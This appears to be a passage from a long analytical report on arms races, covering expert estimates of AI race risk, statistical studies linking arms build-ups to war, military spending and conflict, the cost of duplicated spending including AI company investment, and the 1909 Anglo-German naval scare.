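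Saeri and colleagues describe these percentages as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of past fires, but nobody has a comparable record of AI races. The paper gives a range of 12.0 to 21.6 percent around the average, which indicates how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts. The range does not account for any mistake that all such experts share.

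The estimate may be too high. It comes only from the 68 experts who claimed expertise in competitive dynamics, and people who study a danger may be unusually worried about it. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competition was not among the five most common choices. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes a much higher probability than forecasters with good records do. But the surveyed experts answered in late 2025, and AI has advanced considerably since then.

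In the survey's description of competitive dynamics, a race increases the risk of unsafe releases, so the experts were judging how bad the results would be rather than whether races have that effect. Some of their reasoning also came from other industries. One expected AI companies to release products they knew to be harmful, as car and chemical companies had done. The panel was not wholly independent of the theory of AI races, since Han and Ó hÉigeartaigh helped write the survey and many of its authors also took part as experts.

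The estimate also doesn't show how much harm a race would add, because the experts weren't asked to compare the same AI development with and without one. In a second scenario, governments and organisations made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, and the experts' estimate for competition fell to 7 percent. The researchers left those efforts largely undefined, so each expert could imagine different ones. One expert suggested that AI developers could form an insurance company owned by its policyholders, which would set minimum standards and let them police one another. The same expert was less certain what could be done about competition between countries.

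## Statistical studies of arms build-ups and war

Political scientists have enough cases of states arming and fighting since 1816 to count how often war followed an arms race. Most of these researchers start from militarized disputes, confrontations in which at least one state threatens, displays or uses force. Gibler and Miller (2023) use the same three categories to catalogue individual events from 1816 to 2014. Most disputes end without a war, so researchers can ask whether those that follow an arms race become wars more often than other disputes do.

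### Four counts of disputes

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, made the first systematic comparison of serious disputes between major powers with and without arms races. Diehl (1983), in an article of the same title, repeated it with different rules and got a very different answer. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the disagreement with a larger set of disputes. In 2025, Steven Miller repeated the comparison with newer data on rival states.

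| | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars | First rate divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 19 |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) | 1.9 |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 3.2 |
| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) | 2.6 |

War was more common after arms races in all four counts, but the difference is far larger in Wallace's count than in the others. Critics attributed this to two of his coding decisions.

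Critics objected to how Wallace measured arms races. He fitted a smooth curve to each state's military spending and multiplied the two growth rates. If both states' spending grows by 10 percent a year, the score is 100. But if one state's grows by 50 percent and the other's by 3, the score is 150, so a build-up by one side can score higher than a race in which both are arming quickly. Diehl instead required rapid growth on both sides. Critics also said they could not reproduce Wallace's list of arms races.

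The other decision was to split wars between alliances into pairs of states. Suppose ten disputes follow arms races and two of them become wars, a rate of 20 percent. If each war has three states on each side, it contains nine opposing pairs, so the two wars count as 18. If the eight peaceful disputes involve only two states each, the rate becomes 18 of 26, or 69 percent. These pairs are not independent evidence, because a government that joins a war to help an ally does not decide separately whether to fight each of the ally's enemies.

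Most of the evidence supporting Wallace's finding came from the two world wars. One of his pairs of countries was the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when both had already been fighting other countries for years. Their military spending by then was mainly a result of war, so it provides little evidence about whether arming leads to war.

Diehl counted each dispute once and concluded that there was no apparent relationship between arms races and escalation. Treating the two centuries separately or allowing for one-sided build-ups did not change this. However, only 12 of his 86 disputes followed an arms race. Those 12 led to war at nearly twice the rate of the others, but with so few cases, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. His figures are therefore compatible with either no effect or a moderate one.

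Morrow (1989), in *A Twist of Truth*, reports that Mike Horn also reanalysed Wallace's disputes, in 1984, and found higher rates of war than Diehl did. At most nine of 15 arms races lasting six years ended in war, and six of 13 lasting twelve years. Morrow calls the idea behind these studies the "tinderbox hypothesis", which holds that an arms race need not start a war but creates a situation in which a small incident can. He judged the hypothesis only partly true, because disputes after arms races became wars more often than other disputes, but not overwhelmingly so.

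Sample applied both Diehl's and Horn's measures of an arms race to different sets of disputes. In every combination, arms races had a positive and statistically significant link with war. The figures in the table come from Diehl's measure, applied to all militarized disputes between major powers instead of only the serious ones. She also followed up disputes that Wallace and Diehl had both classified as arms races without a war, and found that many of the countries involved were at war with each other within five years.

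Rivals can keep arming after a crisis ends peacefully, so a study that stops at the end of the crisis can miss a later war. Tracking each dispute for five years can catch such wars, but it also gives other causes more time to produce one. The comparison is therefore fair only if disputes without an arms race are tracked for the same five years.

Miller counted confrontations between strategic rivals, meaning states whose leaders see each other as enemies, and defined a war as a confrontation with at least 1,000 deaths between the two. His notes on the data, *Mutual Military Build-Ups and War*, define an arms race as a period of at least three years in which both rivals' military spending or personnel grew by at least 8 percent a year, with historical evidence that each was arming against the other. He made the dataset for teaching and has warned that his measure of build-ups is unfinished.

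### Testing whether the difference is due to chance

A chi-squared test compares the counts in a table with the counts expected if arms races and war were unrelated. In Sample's table, 31 of 257 disputes, or 12.1 percent, became wars. At that rate, about 6.4 of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race would have become wars, but 14 did.

To find out how unusual this is, a researcher subtracts the expected count from the actual one, squares the result and divides it by the expected count. The same calculation applies to each group of disputes:

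| | Actual | Expected | Squared difference divided by expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race, war | 14 | 6.4 | 9.05 |
| Arms race, no war | 39 | 46.6 | 1.24 |
| No arms race, war | 17 | 24.6 | 2.35 |
| No arms race, no war | 187 | 179.4 | 0.32 |

The last column adds up to about 13. For a table of this size, chance alone produces a total above 3.84 5 percent of the time, and a total of 13 or more about three times in 10,000. Diehl's figures give a total of only 1.06.

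The test assumes that each dispute is independent, but pairs of states from the same war are not independent. If seven of the 14 wars after arms races were dropped as repeated entries for one war, the test's total would fall to about 2, and the result would no longer be significant. Sample checked this by removing the disputed pairs from the world wars. Her findings changed little, and not in the direction critics expected.

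Statistical significance also does not measure how many wars arms races might explain. Arms races might make a dispute considerably more dangerous and still explain few wars. In Sample's data, 14 of the 53 disputes that followed arms races became wars. At the rate for other disputes, about four would have. So even if arms races caused the whole difference, they would account for about ten of Sample's 31 wars. The same calculation gives 22 of Wallace's 26 wars but only 12 of Miller's 200. Miller's share is small largely because only 4 percent of his confrontations followed an arms race, compared with 21 percent of Sample's disputes.

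### Arms races that never lead to a dispute

A deeper problem is that all four counts start from disputes, so they leave out rivals that armed but never confronted each other. If arming deters, these are the cases in which it worked.

Suppose there are 100 pairs of hostile states. The table shows what might happen if they do not race, if racing deters them, and if racing provokes them.

| 100 pairs of states | Disputes | Wars | Share of disputes that become wars |
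|---|---|---|---|
| No arms race | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Arms race that deters | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Arms race that provokes | 80 | 8 | 10% |

In the second case, the arms race discourages the states from starting minor quarrels, so only the most serious disputes remain. A study of disputes would find that the risk that a dispute would lead to war had doubled, from 10 to 20 percent, although the race had prevented a war. In the third case, the same study would find no effect, although the race had caused three more wars. Such studies can therefore overstate or understate the danger of an arms race, and no statistical test on a dataset of disputes can correct the error.

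Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, identified arms races without regard to whether a dispute followed. They studied strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, including those at peace, and found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. They also used a selection model, which estimates separately what leads rivals into a dispute and what turns a dispute into a war, and found no evidence that arms races deterred either.

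This is better evidence against deterrence than Sample's, because a race that kept two rivals from quarrelling would have counted in favour of deterrence. It still leaves most wars unexplained. In a 2017 survey of this research, Richard Stoll reported that arms races preceded only 13 of 79 wars between 1816 and 1992 in these data.

Some entries in their list are also open to dispute. It includes an arms race between China and Japan from 1940 to 1944, when the two countries were already at war. Miller removed it, along with other cases in which the build-up was mobilisation for a war already under way. Counting such cases as arms races exaggerates the link with war. He also removed a supposed race between Ethiopia and Somalia in the 1970s, because the data show only one year of Somali mobilisation. Miller still found a clear link with war after these corrections, but his table starts from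 confrontations, so it does not resolve the question about deterrence.

### Whether hostility causes both

States that hate each other are likely both to arm and to fight, so arms build-ups and wars could be correlated even if arming had no effect on the risk of war. This is the statistical version of Glaser's point that a dangerous neighbour, rather than the arming, may cause war.

Suppose very hostile pairs of states have a 30 percent chance of war and less hostile pairs a 5 percent chance, whether or not they race. Very hostile pairs race more often:

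| | Pairs that race | Wars among them | Pairs that do not race | Wars among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hostile | 80 | 24 | 20 | 6 |
| Less hostile | 20 | 1 | 80 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 25 | 100 | 10 |

In this example, racing has no effect on whether pairs of states fight, yet pairs that race fight two and a half times as often as those that do not, about the same ratio as in Miller's table. The false link disappears when a researcher compares very hostile pairs only with one another, because 30 percent of them fight whether or not they race.

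Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, asked whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. The link is direct if an arms race gives a government a reason to attack, such as a temporary lead. It is indirect if the race worsens relations, which then leads to war. It is spurious if hostility causes both the race and the war. They wanted studies that followed rivals over time, included minor powers, relied less on spending figures and considered several causes at once. Sample (1998), in *Furthering the Investigation into the Effects of Arms Buildups*, agreed with many of these suggestions.

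Gibler and colleagues studied only rivals, which is one way to compare states with similar levels of hostility. But a rivalry can last a century and be much more bitter in some decades than in others. If two rivals arm mainly in the bitter decades, hostility could still explain the link between arms build-ups and war.

Rider, Findley and Diehl (2011) compared rivalries from 1816 to 2000 and found that arms races made war more likely mainly in rivalries that had already produced many disputes. Governments in such rivalries have repeatedly faced each other's threats and may be quicker to see a new weapon as preparation for an attack.

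The result depends partly on how researchers define a rivalry. Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou compare the two main approaches. Under the first, states are rivals if they have repeatedly confronted each other, which other researchers can check easily. But this approach cannot explain why disputes begin, because disputes are already part of the definition. Under the second, states are rivals if their leaders saw each other as enemies. This can help to explain how disputes begin, but it is harder to reproduce because it relies on judgements about what leaders thought.

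In 2012, Sample re-examined the link between arms build-ups and war using three measures of rivalry, and found that build-ups on both sides made disputes more likely to become wars, both between rivals and between other states. This is evidence against the idea that hostility alone explains the link, though no measure of rivalry fully captures hostility.

Controlling for hostility can also hide harm done by arms build-ups. Suppose two friendly states become enemies because each is alarmed by the other's new fleet, and they later go to war. A researcher who compares them only with other hostile states will attribute the war to hostility, although the fleets created the hostility. Grey thought something like this happened between Britain and Germany. A researcher therefore has to know whether the arming or the hostility came first, and a table that records only arming and war does not show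 this.

### Before and after 1945

According to Nioutsikos and colleagues, Sample later found that arms races between major powers made war more likely before 1945 but not afterwards. The difference remained when she included minor powers in the analysis, and races between a major and a minor power seldom led to war in either period. John Vasquez and Paul Senese also found a strong effect in the period before nuclear weapons.

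Nuclear weapons are an obvious explanation for the change after 1945, since they made war between major powers far more destructive. But the world also changed in other ways, and major powers have fought each other so rarely since then that it is hard to separate these explanations statistically. For the same reason, the absence of a link after 1945 does not prove that a nuclear arms race is safe. If such a race had a 1 percent chance of causing a nuclear war each year, the chance of avoiding one for 40 years would be about 67 percent.

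### Why build-ups are not always races

Most of these studies measure what Nioutsikos and colleagues prefer to call a "mutual military buildup", because rivals' budgets can rise together without either responding to the other. A buildup becomes an arms race only if the rivals are competing, and to establish that, researchers need evidence of what the governments thought.

Studies of Greece and Turkey have reached very different results depending on their method. Some researchers have found simultaneous build-ups in 1934–1936 and 1975–1978. Others have found none at any point in Greece's relations with Turkey or the Ottoman Empire, although the two sides fought four wars and clearly raced to buy battleships between 1912 and 1914.

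The battleship race also nearly caused a war between Greece and the Ottoman Empire, which no dataset records because it was never fought. After losing to the Greek navy in the First Balkan War, the Ottoman navy arranged to buy two dreadnoughts, the most powerful warships of the time. Greece ordered its own, but they would arrive later. The Greek prime minister, Eleftherios Venizelos, and a senior staff officer, Ioannis Metaxas, began to consider attacking before the Ottoman ships were ready. Nioutsikos and colleagues believe that only the First World War prevented an attack, because Britain took the two Ottoman ships for its own navy.

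This example fits Morrow's explanation of why only some arms races end in war. He argued that an arms race is dangerous when military superiority swings from one side to the other, since a government with a temporary advantage has a reason to use it. Average growth in spending would not reveal such a swing. If two rivals each increased spending by 10 percent a year, the figures would be the same whether all the ships arrived together or one side received its ships in 1914 and the other in 1916.

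### Military spending and conflict since 1948

In *Military Spending and War* (2025), the economists Benmelech and Monteiro asked more broadly whether countries that raise military spending become more likely to be in an armed conflict. They used more recent data, covering 161 countries over 75 years, and counted any conflict that involved at least one government and killed at least 25 people in battle in a year. By this measure, the average country was in conflict in 26 percent of years, with civil conflict in 24 percent and conflict between states in 3 percent.

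In Benmelech and Monteiro's data, a 12 percent increase in military spending, the average size of a yearly change, is associated with a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the chance of conflict. The link was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero when they compared each country with itself in other years and removed changes that affected all countries in the same year. It was smaller still when they accounted for whether the country had been in conflict the year before, which is by far the best predictor of conflict.

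Over a longer period, the estimated effect was slightly less conflict. Fifteen years after a 12 percent increase in military spending, the chance of conflict was about 0.6 percentage points lower, so it would fall from 26 to 25.4 percent. If a country raised spending by 12 percent every year for ten years, the chance would fall only to about 24 percent, while its military budget would more than triple.

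Spending may still have been harmful for part of the period. When Benmelech and Monteiro used only the years up to a given date, the estimated short-run effect was positive for every end date until 1997, though it had been declining since the 1970s. The lack of an effect across all 75 years may therefore partly reflect the decades after the Cold War, when most conflicts were between governments and rebels.

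The direction of causation is also uncertain. Governments often spend more when they expect a war, which would make spending look more dangerous than it is. Benmelech and Monteiro therefore regard their estimates as upper limits, meaning the true effect of spending is at least as peaceful as it appears. But the opposite bias is also possible. A government that becomes better at collecting taxes and policing its territory can afford a larger army and may also face fewer rebellions, even if the army deters nobody.

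The researchers estimated that, to explain the results, any hidden causes would have to be at least 1.5 times as closely related to military spending and conflict as the factors they had included. They think this is unlikely. Adding national income to the calculation also barely changed the results, although income is only a rough guide to how well a government controls its territory.

### Which conflicts become less likely

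The long-run fall was mainly in civil conflict. A 12 percent increase in military spending reduced the probability of civil conflict by 2.2 percent of its average after 15 years, but had no discernible effect on conflict between states. The reduction was 2.3 percent after 20 years in countries with deep ethnic divisions, where rebellion is more likely, and there was none in less divided countries. A larger army may persuade rebels that they would lose, which is different from deterring a rival in an arms race.

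The fall was also limited to democracies, defined as the more democratic half of countries in each year. For them, a 12 percent increase reduced the long-run chance of conflict by 3.6 percent of the average. For the other half, it was associated with a rise of 0.84 percent, which Benmelech and Monteiro treat as little or no effect. They suggest that democracies are more likely to arm for defence. This agrees with Glaser's view that the same weapons can have different effects depending on who holds them, but democracies also differ from autocracies in many other ways.

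Military spending also affects how deadly a war is. When the combined spending of all participants in a conflict was 12 percent higher, battle deaths rose by 1.8 percent, or about 22 a year. A country that spent 12 percent more lost 3.4 percent fewer of its own people. Higher spending may therefore protect the country that pays for it while making the war deadlier overall. Studies that measure only whether wars occur don't capture this effect.

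To examine conflict between states more directly, Benmelech and Monteiro added together the military spending of each pair of countries. Increases in this total had no statistically significant effect on direct fighting between the two countries at any point in the next 20 years. They found a fall in conflict only when they also counted indirect conflict, such as one country helping the other's enemies. By this broader measure, an 11 percent increase in the pair's spending reduced the probability of conflict by about 5.4 percent, from 2 percent a year to about 1.9 percent.

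This result is based on at most 61 conflicts and depends on which pairs of countries are included. Benmelech and Monteiro left out pairs that had no direct or indirect conflict between 1948 and 2023, reasoning that spending could hardly affect the chance of war between, for example, Nigeria and Chile. But this rule also leaves out rivals that armed against each other without any conflict throughout the period, including any whose weapons deterred it. When they included all pairs, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

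### Why one country's spending is not a race

Benmelech and Monteiro's results count against the claim that higher military spending soon leads to conflict. They are much weaker evidence about arms races, because many of the spending increases in the data may not have led a rival to build up in response.

A rise in two countries' combined military spending is not enough to identify an arms race. Suppose one country spends $100 billion and its rival $10 billion. Their combined spending rises by 10 percent if the larger country adds $11 billion and the rival adds nothing, and also if each raises its own spending by 10 percent. Only the second case might be a race. If the smaller country doubled its budget in response to a threat, the total would rise by only 9 percent, although the larger country would have much more reason for alarm.

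Studies of one country's spending can also miss the security dilemma. Suppose that when either of two rivals arms, its own risk of being attacked falls by 2 percentage points and the other's rises by 3. A study of each country's own spending, with the rival's held constant, would find that arming reduces risk. But if both arm, each country's risk rises by 1 point.

The method of removing changes common to all countries is also least able to detect the effects of a general arms race. If every country raised its military spending by 10 percent in the same year, and all became more likely to fight as a result, the calculation would attribute the increased danger to the year rather than to the spending.

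## Estimates of what arms races waste

An arms race wastes only the part of a military budget that rivals' responses cancel. Richardson's equations separate that part from what each country would have spent anyway, but published budgets show only the total, so researchers have to infer the waste from how countries respond to one another.

### What the world spends

SIPRI (2026) puts world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion, or $352 per person. This was 2.5 percent of world output, the highest share since 2009. Spending rose by 2.9 percent after inflation, the eleventh annual rise in a row, and by 41 percent from 2016 to 2025. US spending fell by 7.5 percent in 2025, mainly because the country gave less military aid, which SIPRI counts as spending by the donor. Spending in the rest of the world rose by 9.2 percent.

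These totals combine spending that has very different causes. Algeria spent $25.4 billion and Morocco $6.3 billion, largely because of tensions between them, especially over Western Sahara. Some of each country's spending probably offset the other's. Ukraine spent $84.1 billion, or 40 percent of its output, while fighting off an invasion. Nigeria's spending rose by 55 percent as it fought insurgents rather than a rival state. Governments can also waste money without any rival. Collier and Hoeffler (2002) report in *Military Expenditure* that Nigeria's navy came to have more admirals than ships during a long period of military rule.

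Nuclear weapons make up about 4 percent of world military spending. *Premeditated* (2026), a report by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent $118.8 billion on them in 2025, 19 percent more than the year before. The United States spent $69.2 billion and accounted for nearly three quarters of the increase. The figure for China, $13.5 billion, is much less certain. ICAN assumes that China spends 4 percent of its military budget on nuclear weapons, so the estimate rises whenever the whole budget does, and it cannot show whether China spent more on its nuclear forces because the United States did.

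Spending in a single year also understates the long-term cost of ordering such weapons. The US Congressional Budget Office projects American nuclear spending of $946 billion from 2025 to 2034, and the submarines now under construction could remain in service until about 2085. If a rival offset the submarines' advantage within a decade, American taxpayers could still be paying for them fifty years later.

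### How much of an increase a neighbour cancels

In one of the best-known studies of how countries respond to their neighbours' military spending, Collier and Hoeffler estimated that when a country's neighbours spent one percentage point more of their output on the military, the country spent about 0.6 points more. They used data on 161 countries from 1960 to 1999, averaged over five-year periods, and took account of wars, the risk of civil war, income, population and democracy.

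In their hypothetical example, Chile spends $100 million more than planned on military aircraft, and Chile and Argentina each worry only about the other. Argentina responds by spending $60 million, Chile answers with $36 million, Argentina with $22 million, and so on in ever smaller steps, as in Richardson's equations when spending settles. Chile ends up spending an extra $157 million and Argentina an extra $95 million, which offsets 60 percent of Chile's increase and leaves Chile with an advantage of only $62 million. Each dollar of advantage therefore costs Chile about $2.50, rather than the $1 a Chilean minister would expect if he ignored Argentina's response.

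If two countries each initially decided to spend $100 million more, each would end up spending $252 million more and neither would gain any advantage. Collier and Hoeffler thought that wars could cause such increases. A country that has fought another state tends to spend about 1.2 percentage points more of its output on the military afterwards. If two neighbours have fought each other, each also responds to the other's spending, which raises the increase to about 3 points each. Shortly after their war ended in 2000, Ethiopia was spending 7 percent of its output on its military and Eritrea 24 percent. If spending stayed that high, their peacetime military budgets could cost them more than the war had.

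The dollar amounts in the Chilean example hold only if the two economies are the same size, because the estimate is about shares of output. A country also responds less to any one neighbour when it has several to watch.

A more basic problem is that neighbours may spend similar amounts without racing. *The Demand for Military Expenditure in Developing Countries* (Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, 2007) points out that a nearby war or the threat of terrorism can lead every government in a region to arm, and that a wave of democratisation, such as South America's in the 1980s, can lower military budgets throughout it. Collier and Hoeffler acknowledged that governments might just be copying their neighbours, but argued that this made no difference to the amount spent. It does matter for waste, because friendly countries that copy each other's purchases don't make each other less secure, although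 both may be buying weapons they don't need.

Later researchers have found weaker responses. In *Impacts of neighboring countries on military expenditures*, Yesilyurt and Elhorst followed 144 countries from 1993 to 2007, controlling for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all of them in the same year. When neighbours' military spending as a share of output rose by 10 percent, a country's own share rose by about 2.4 percent in the same year. Budgets change slowly, and the estimates imply that the response would eventually grow to about 5 percent if the neighbours kept spending at the higher level. The method cannot separate a response to neighbours from a response to a danger that affects only one region.

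Dunne and colleagues studied 98 developing countries from 1981 to 1997. A 10 percent rise in the combined military spending of a country's potential enemies was associated with an average rise of only 0.4 percent in the share of output the country spent on its own military. When they estimated the response separately for 48 countries, 19 clearly spent more when their rivals did, five clearly spent less, and 24 showed no clear response.

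Even the small average response may be to hostility rather than weapons, because the combined spending of a country's rivals also rises when a friendly neighbour becomes an enemy, even if the neighbour buys nothing new. Dunne and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Ido Oren, which found that India and Pakistan each spent more when hostility between them rose, but slightly less when the other's military spending rose. Using newer data on 136 countries, *Determining Military Expenditures* (Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, 2009) found no clear response to rivals, but countries did respond to a wider group made up mostly of neighbours, both friendly and hostile. If arms races were the main reason budgets move together, the response to rivals should have been the stronger one.

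How much money an arms race appears to waste depends heavily on the estimate of how strongly rivals respond to each other's spending. The table shows what would happen if one of two rivals with equal budgets and economies decided to spend $100 million more, and each then responded to the other at the estimated rate.

| Estimate used | First country's extra spending | Rival's extra spending | Advantage gained | Share cancelled |
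|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collier and Hoeffler | $157 million | $95 million | $62 million | 60% |
| Yesilyurt and Elhorst, eventual response | $133 million | $67 million | $67 million | 50% |
| Yesilyurt and Elhorst, same year | $106 million | $26 million | $80 million | 24% |
| Dunne and colleagues (2007), average response to rivals | $100 million | $4 million | $96 million | 4% |

If these shares applied to all military spending, the world would be wasting roughly $110 billion to $1.7 trillion a year. Neither figure is a serious estimate, because many neighbours are allies and much military spending has nothing to do with neighbours. But the range is too wide to justify quoting a single figure for what arms races waste, and the share wasted by a particular pair of countries could be higher or lower than any of these.

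### Whether cancelled spending buys anything

Argentina's $95 million at least keeps Chile's advantage from being larger, so the money is wasted only if both countries could have spent less. Collier and Hoeffler assume that neighbours could be about equally safe at many levels of spending, as long as they all raised or cut it together. This is plausible for tanks on a border, but less so for very small nuclear forces, which, as Schelling showed, a country that cheated could overwhelm more easily.

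Military spending might also prevent wars inside a country, which would benefit its neighbours too. Collier and Hoeffler found no sign that it deterred rebellion, even though governments spent more when the risk of civil war was high. Benmelech and Monteiro, using more recent data, found a small long-run fall in civil conflict. If they are right, some of the spending that looks wasteful between neighbours helps reduce conflict within countries.

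Collier and Hoeffler's results changed with their methods. In 2002 they found that development aid had no effect on a country's military spending, but in the version published in a journal in 2007, they reported that aid was an important influence and fuelled regional arms races.

They proposed that neighbours agree on joint cuts. They thought such agreements were rare because governments could not see each other's budgets in time to catch a cheat. International lenders such as the World Bank, which see more of those budgets than a hostile neighbour can, could check whether each side kept its promise and cut aid to any side that did not.

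### What countries give up

UN member states asked Secretary-General António Guterres to report on how rising military spending affects development. In *The Security We Need* (2025), he argued that the increase was not making the world more peaceful and was taking money from more useful purposes. Ending world hunger by 2030, for example, would cost about $93 billion a year, less than 4 percent of the $2.7 trillion the world spent on its militaries in 2024.

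Like Eisenhower's schools and hospitals, this comparison is about the direct cost. It shows what the money could buy, but not what would happen if countries stopped racing. An end to racing would free only the money that rivals cut from their arms budgets, although 4 percent of today's spending would cover the $93 billion. Governments might also use the savings for tax cuts or subsidies instead of food.

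Some governments have made this trade-off openly. Britain cut its foreign aid budget to help pay for its armed forces, and SIPRI expects that further increases in military spending will probably require higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. Germany has exempted military spending above 1 percent of output from its limit on government borrowing, so future taxpayers will bear more of the cost. In Russia, the civilian part of the social policy budget has shrunk steadily since 2022, while the military-related part has grown every year.

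The effect of military spending on economic growth depends on what the money would otherwise have paid for. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, argues that developing countries lose most, because military spending often displaces health, education and infrastructure, which do much more for long-term growth. These countries also import most of their weapons, so buying them creates few jobs at home. Collier and Hoeffler cite a 1996 study by Knight and colleagues, which found that military spending significantly reduced growth. Because slower growth makes civil war more likely, military spending may indirectly make a poor country less safe.

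### What military spending gives back

Military research can produce knowledge that remains useful after a rival has matched the weapon. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2025), by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, uses changes in defence research budgets to estimate the effects of government-funded research on industries in wealthy countries and firms in France. A 10 percent increase in government-funded research led companies to increase their own research spending by roughly 5 percent, and productivity also rose. Private research increased in the same industry abroad too, so a country's rivals may share in the benefit.

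These results suggest that some military spending benefits the economy, but they apply to research, not to salaries, fuel or ammunition. They also do not show that a weapons programme is the best way to get that benefit. A government that wanted better materials or faster computers could fund the research directly without alarming its neighbours.

*Guns and Growth* (2025), written by the economist Ethan Ilzetzki for the Kiel Institute, estimated that raising European countries' military spending from 2 to 3.5 percent of output could increase their output by 0.9 to 1.5 percent, but only if they bought advanced weapons made in Europe instead of relying heavily on American ones. That growth would cover 60 to 100 percent of the extra spending. At the lower end, Europeans would still have to give up civilian goods and services worth 0.6 percent of output.

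The economic benefit does not depend on whether the weapons make anyone safer. If Russia matched all of Europe's new weapons, Europe would have no military advantage, but its factories would still have gained orders and experience. The resulting growth would make the arms race cheaper. A new railway would also create orders and experience, and Europeans could travel on it afterwards.

### How much AI companies duplicate

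The largest technology companies now invest on a scale comparable to military budgets. At the start of 2026, Amazon forecast investing about $200 billion during the year, Alphabet $175 to $185 billion and Meta $115 to $135 billion. Much of the money is for AI data centres and chips, though Amazon's figure also covers other projects, such as warehouse robots and satellites. The three forecasts total $490 to $520 billion, which is more than four times what ICAN estimates all nuclear-armed states spent on nuclear weapons in 2025, and more than a sixth of world military spending.

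As with military budgets, only part of this is waste. Computers that serve paying customers do useful work even if a rival has built a data centre too. Training a model is more likely to duplicate a rival's effort, because several companies pay to develop systems with similar abilities. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, around $5 billion on research and training and $2 billion on serving users. The company has since gained many more users, so the split may now be very different.

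Suppose three companies each spend $20 billion on research and produce models of about equal ability. A joint project might have needed only $30 billion, including the separate experiments still worth doing, so the other $30 billion went to duplicated work. But competition may also have led the companies to charge less or to try ideas that a single project would have ignored. Three companies are better than one if customers gain more than $30 billion from this competition, but if they gain only $10 billion, the race has wasted $20 billion.

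How much the companies duplicate each other's work also depends on what they share. When one publishes a better training method, the others don't have to spend money rediscovering it. A company in a close race has more reason to keep the method secret, so racing can increase duplication even if no company raises its budget.

Part of the spending pays for speed. A company that wants its chips a year early may have to outbid its rivals, and if they all raise their bids, none gets ahead. The higher price is a loss to the companies but not necessarily to society, because the chipmaker receives the money. Society loses when the rush uses up real resources, for instance when a company builds temporary power plants that it would not have needed if it had waited a year.

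Rising budgets alone do not show how much of this investment is a response to rivals. AI companies may all be building because their customers want more computing power, just as neighbouring countries may all arm because of the same nearby war. Executives' statements to investors offer some evidence of their motives. In July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the risk of investing too little in AI was far greater than the risk of investing too much. Companies that reason this way will tend to overbuild. Pichai added that Alphabet could find other uses for the infrastructure if it built too much. That is more plausible for buildings and power lines, which last for decades, than for AI chips, which can become obsolete within a few years.

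## Historical cases of rivals arming against each other

Companies' statements to investors reveal only a little about why they spend. Governments leave far more records, and once their archives open, historians can read the minutes, intelligence reports and private letters in which officials explained their decisions. These documents can show whether a minister ordered ships because of a rival, whether he was right about that rival, and whether the new ships changed his choices in a crisis. A table of budgets and wars shows only that two countries armed at the same time and whether war followed.

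Both sides of the debate over whether arms races are dangerous rely on a few famous cases. According to History News Network, peace campaigners during the Cold War pointed to the years before 1914, when rivals armed and then fought. Their opponents pointed to the 1930s, when Britain and France are usually thought to have armed too late to stop Hitler.

### The Anglo-German naval race

In 1898 and 1900, Germany passed laws to build a large battle fleet. Admiral Tirpitz wanted two capital ships, the largest kind of warship, for every three British ones. Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015) explains that Tirpitz thought a fleet of that size would have a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, so Britain would have to accept Germany as an equal world power. Secret German documents state the aim of challenging British sea power.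 According to *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage?* (Defence-in-Depth, 2016), historians of Germany therefore argue about Tirpitz's motive, not about whether the challenge was real.

Britain was slow to respond to Germany's naval expansion, and until after 1906 the Admiralty planned mainly against France and Russia. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship whose guns and armour made older ones obsolete, including Britain's own, which narrowed its lead over Germany. Germany adopted the new type that year at a rate of three large ships a year, and in 1908 raised the rate to four a year for the next four years. By then Japan had destroyed Russia's fleet and Britain had settled its main quarrels with France and Russia, which left Germany as Britain's main rival at sea.

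The naval competition between Britain and Germany caused a public panic in 1909. In October 1908, a Berlin newspaper had reported that two battleships from the following year's programme had been ordered about six months early. *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, by Seligmann, uses the Admiralty's files to reconstruct how Britain investigated. The British naval attaché in Berlin confirmed the story. Sir Trevor Dawson of the arms company Vickers, who also gathered intelligence for the navy, tried to visit a shipyard in Danzig but was refused entry. He walked out on the ice in front of the yard and saw a large battleship that had been begun weeks before its contract was due.

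The Admiralty concluded that ships begun early would be finished early, and revised its forecast for the spring of 1912, when it expected Britain to have 18 dreadnoughts:

| | German dreadnoughts by spring 1912 |
|---|---|
| Earlier British forecast | 13 |
| Admiralty's new forecast | 17 |
| The most it thought possible | 21 |
| Actual number | 10 |

Crowds in Britain demanded eight new battleships with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait." Britain had ordered two the year before. Reginald McKenna, the minister for the navy, was known for opposing high defence spending when he took the job, but he came to support all eight. The admirals let it be known that they would resign if the government ignored their warnings. Britain ordered the eight ships and raised taxes.

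The Chancellor, David Lloyd George, had dismissed the reports as "contractors' gossip", and some historians have suspected the Admiralty of exaggerating the threat to get money. Seligmann's evidence counts against that suspicion. One admiral gave the same figures of 17 and 21 in a private letter to a colleague, whom he had no reason to mislead, and the navy still treated the early contracts as fact in its internal publications in 1913.

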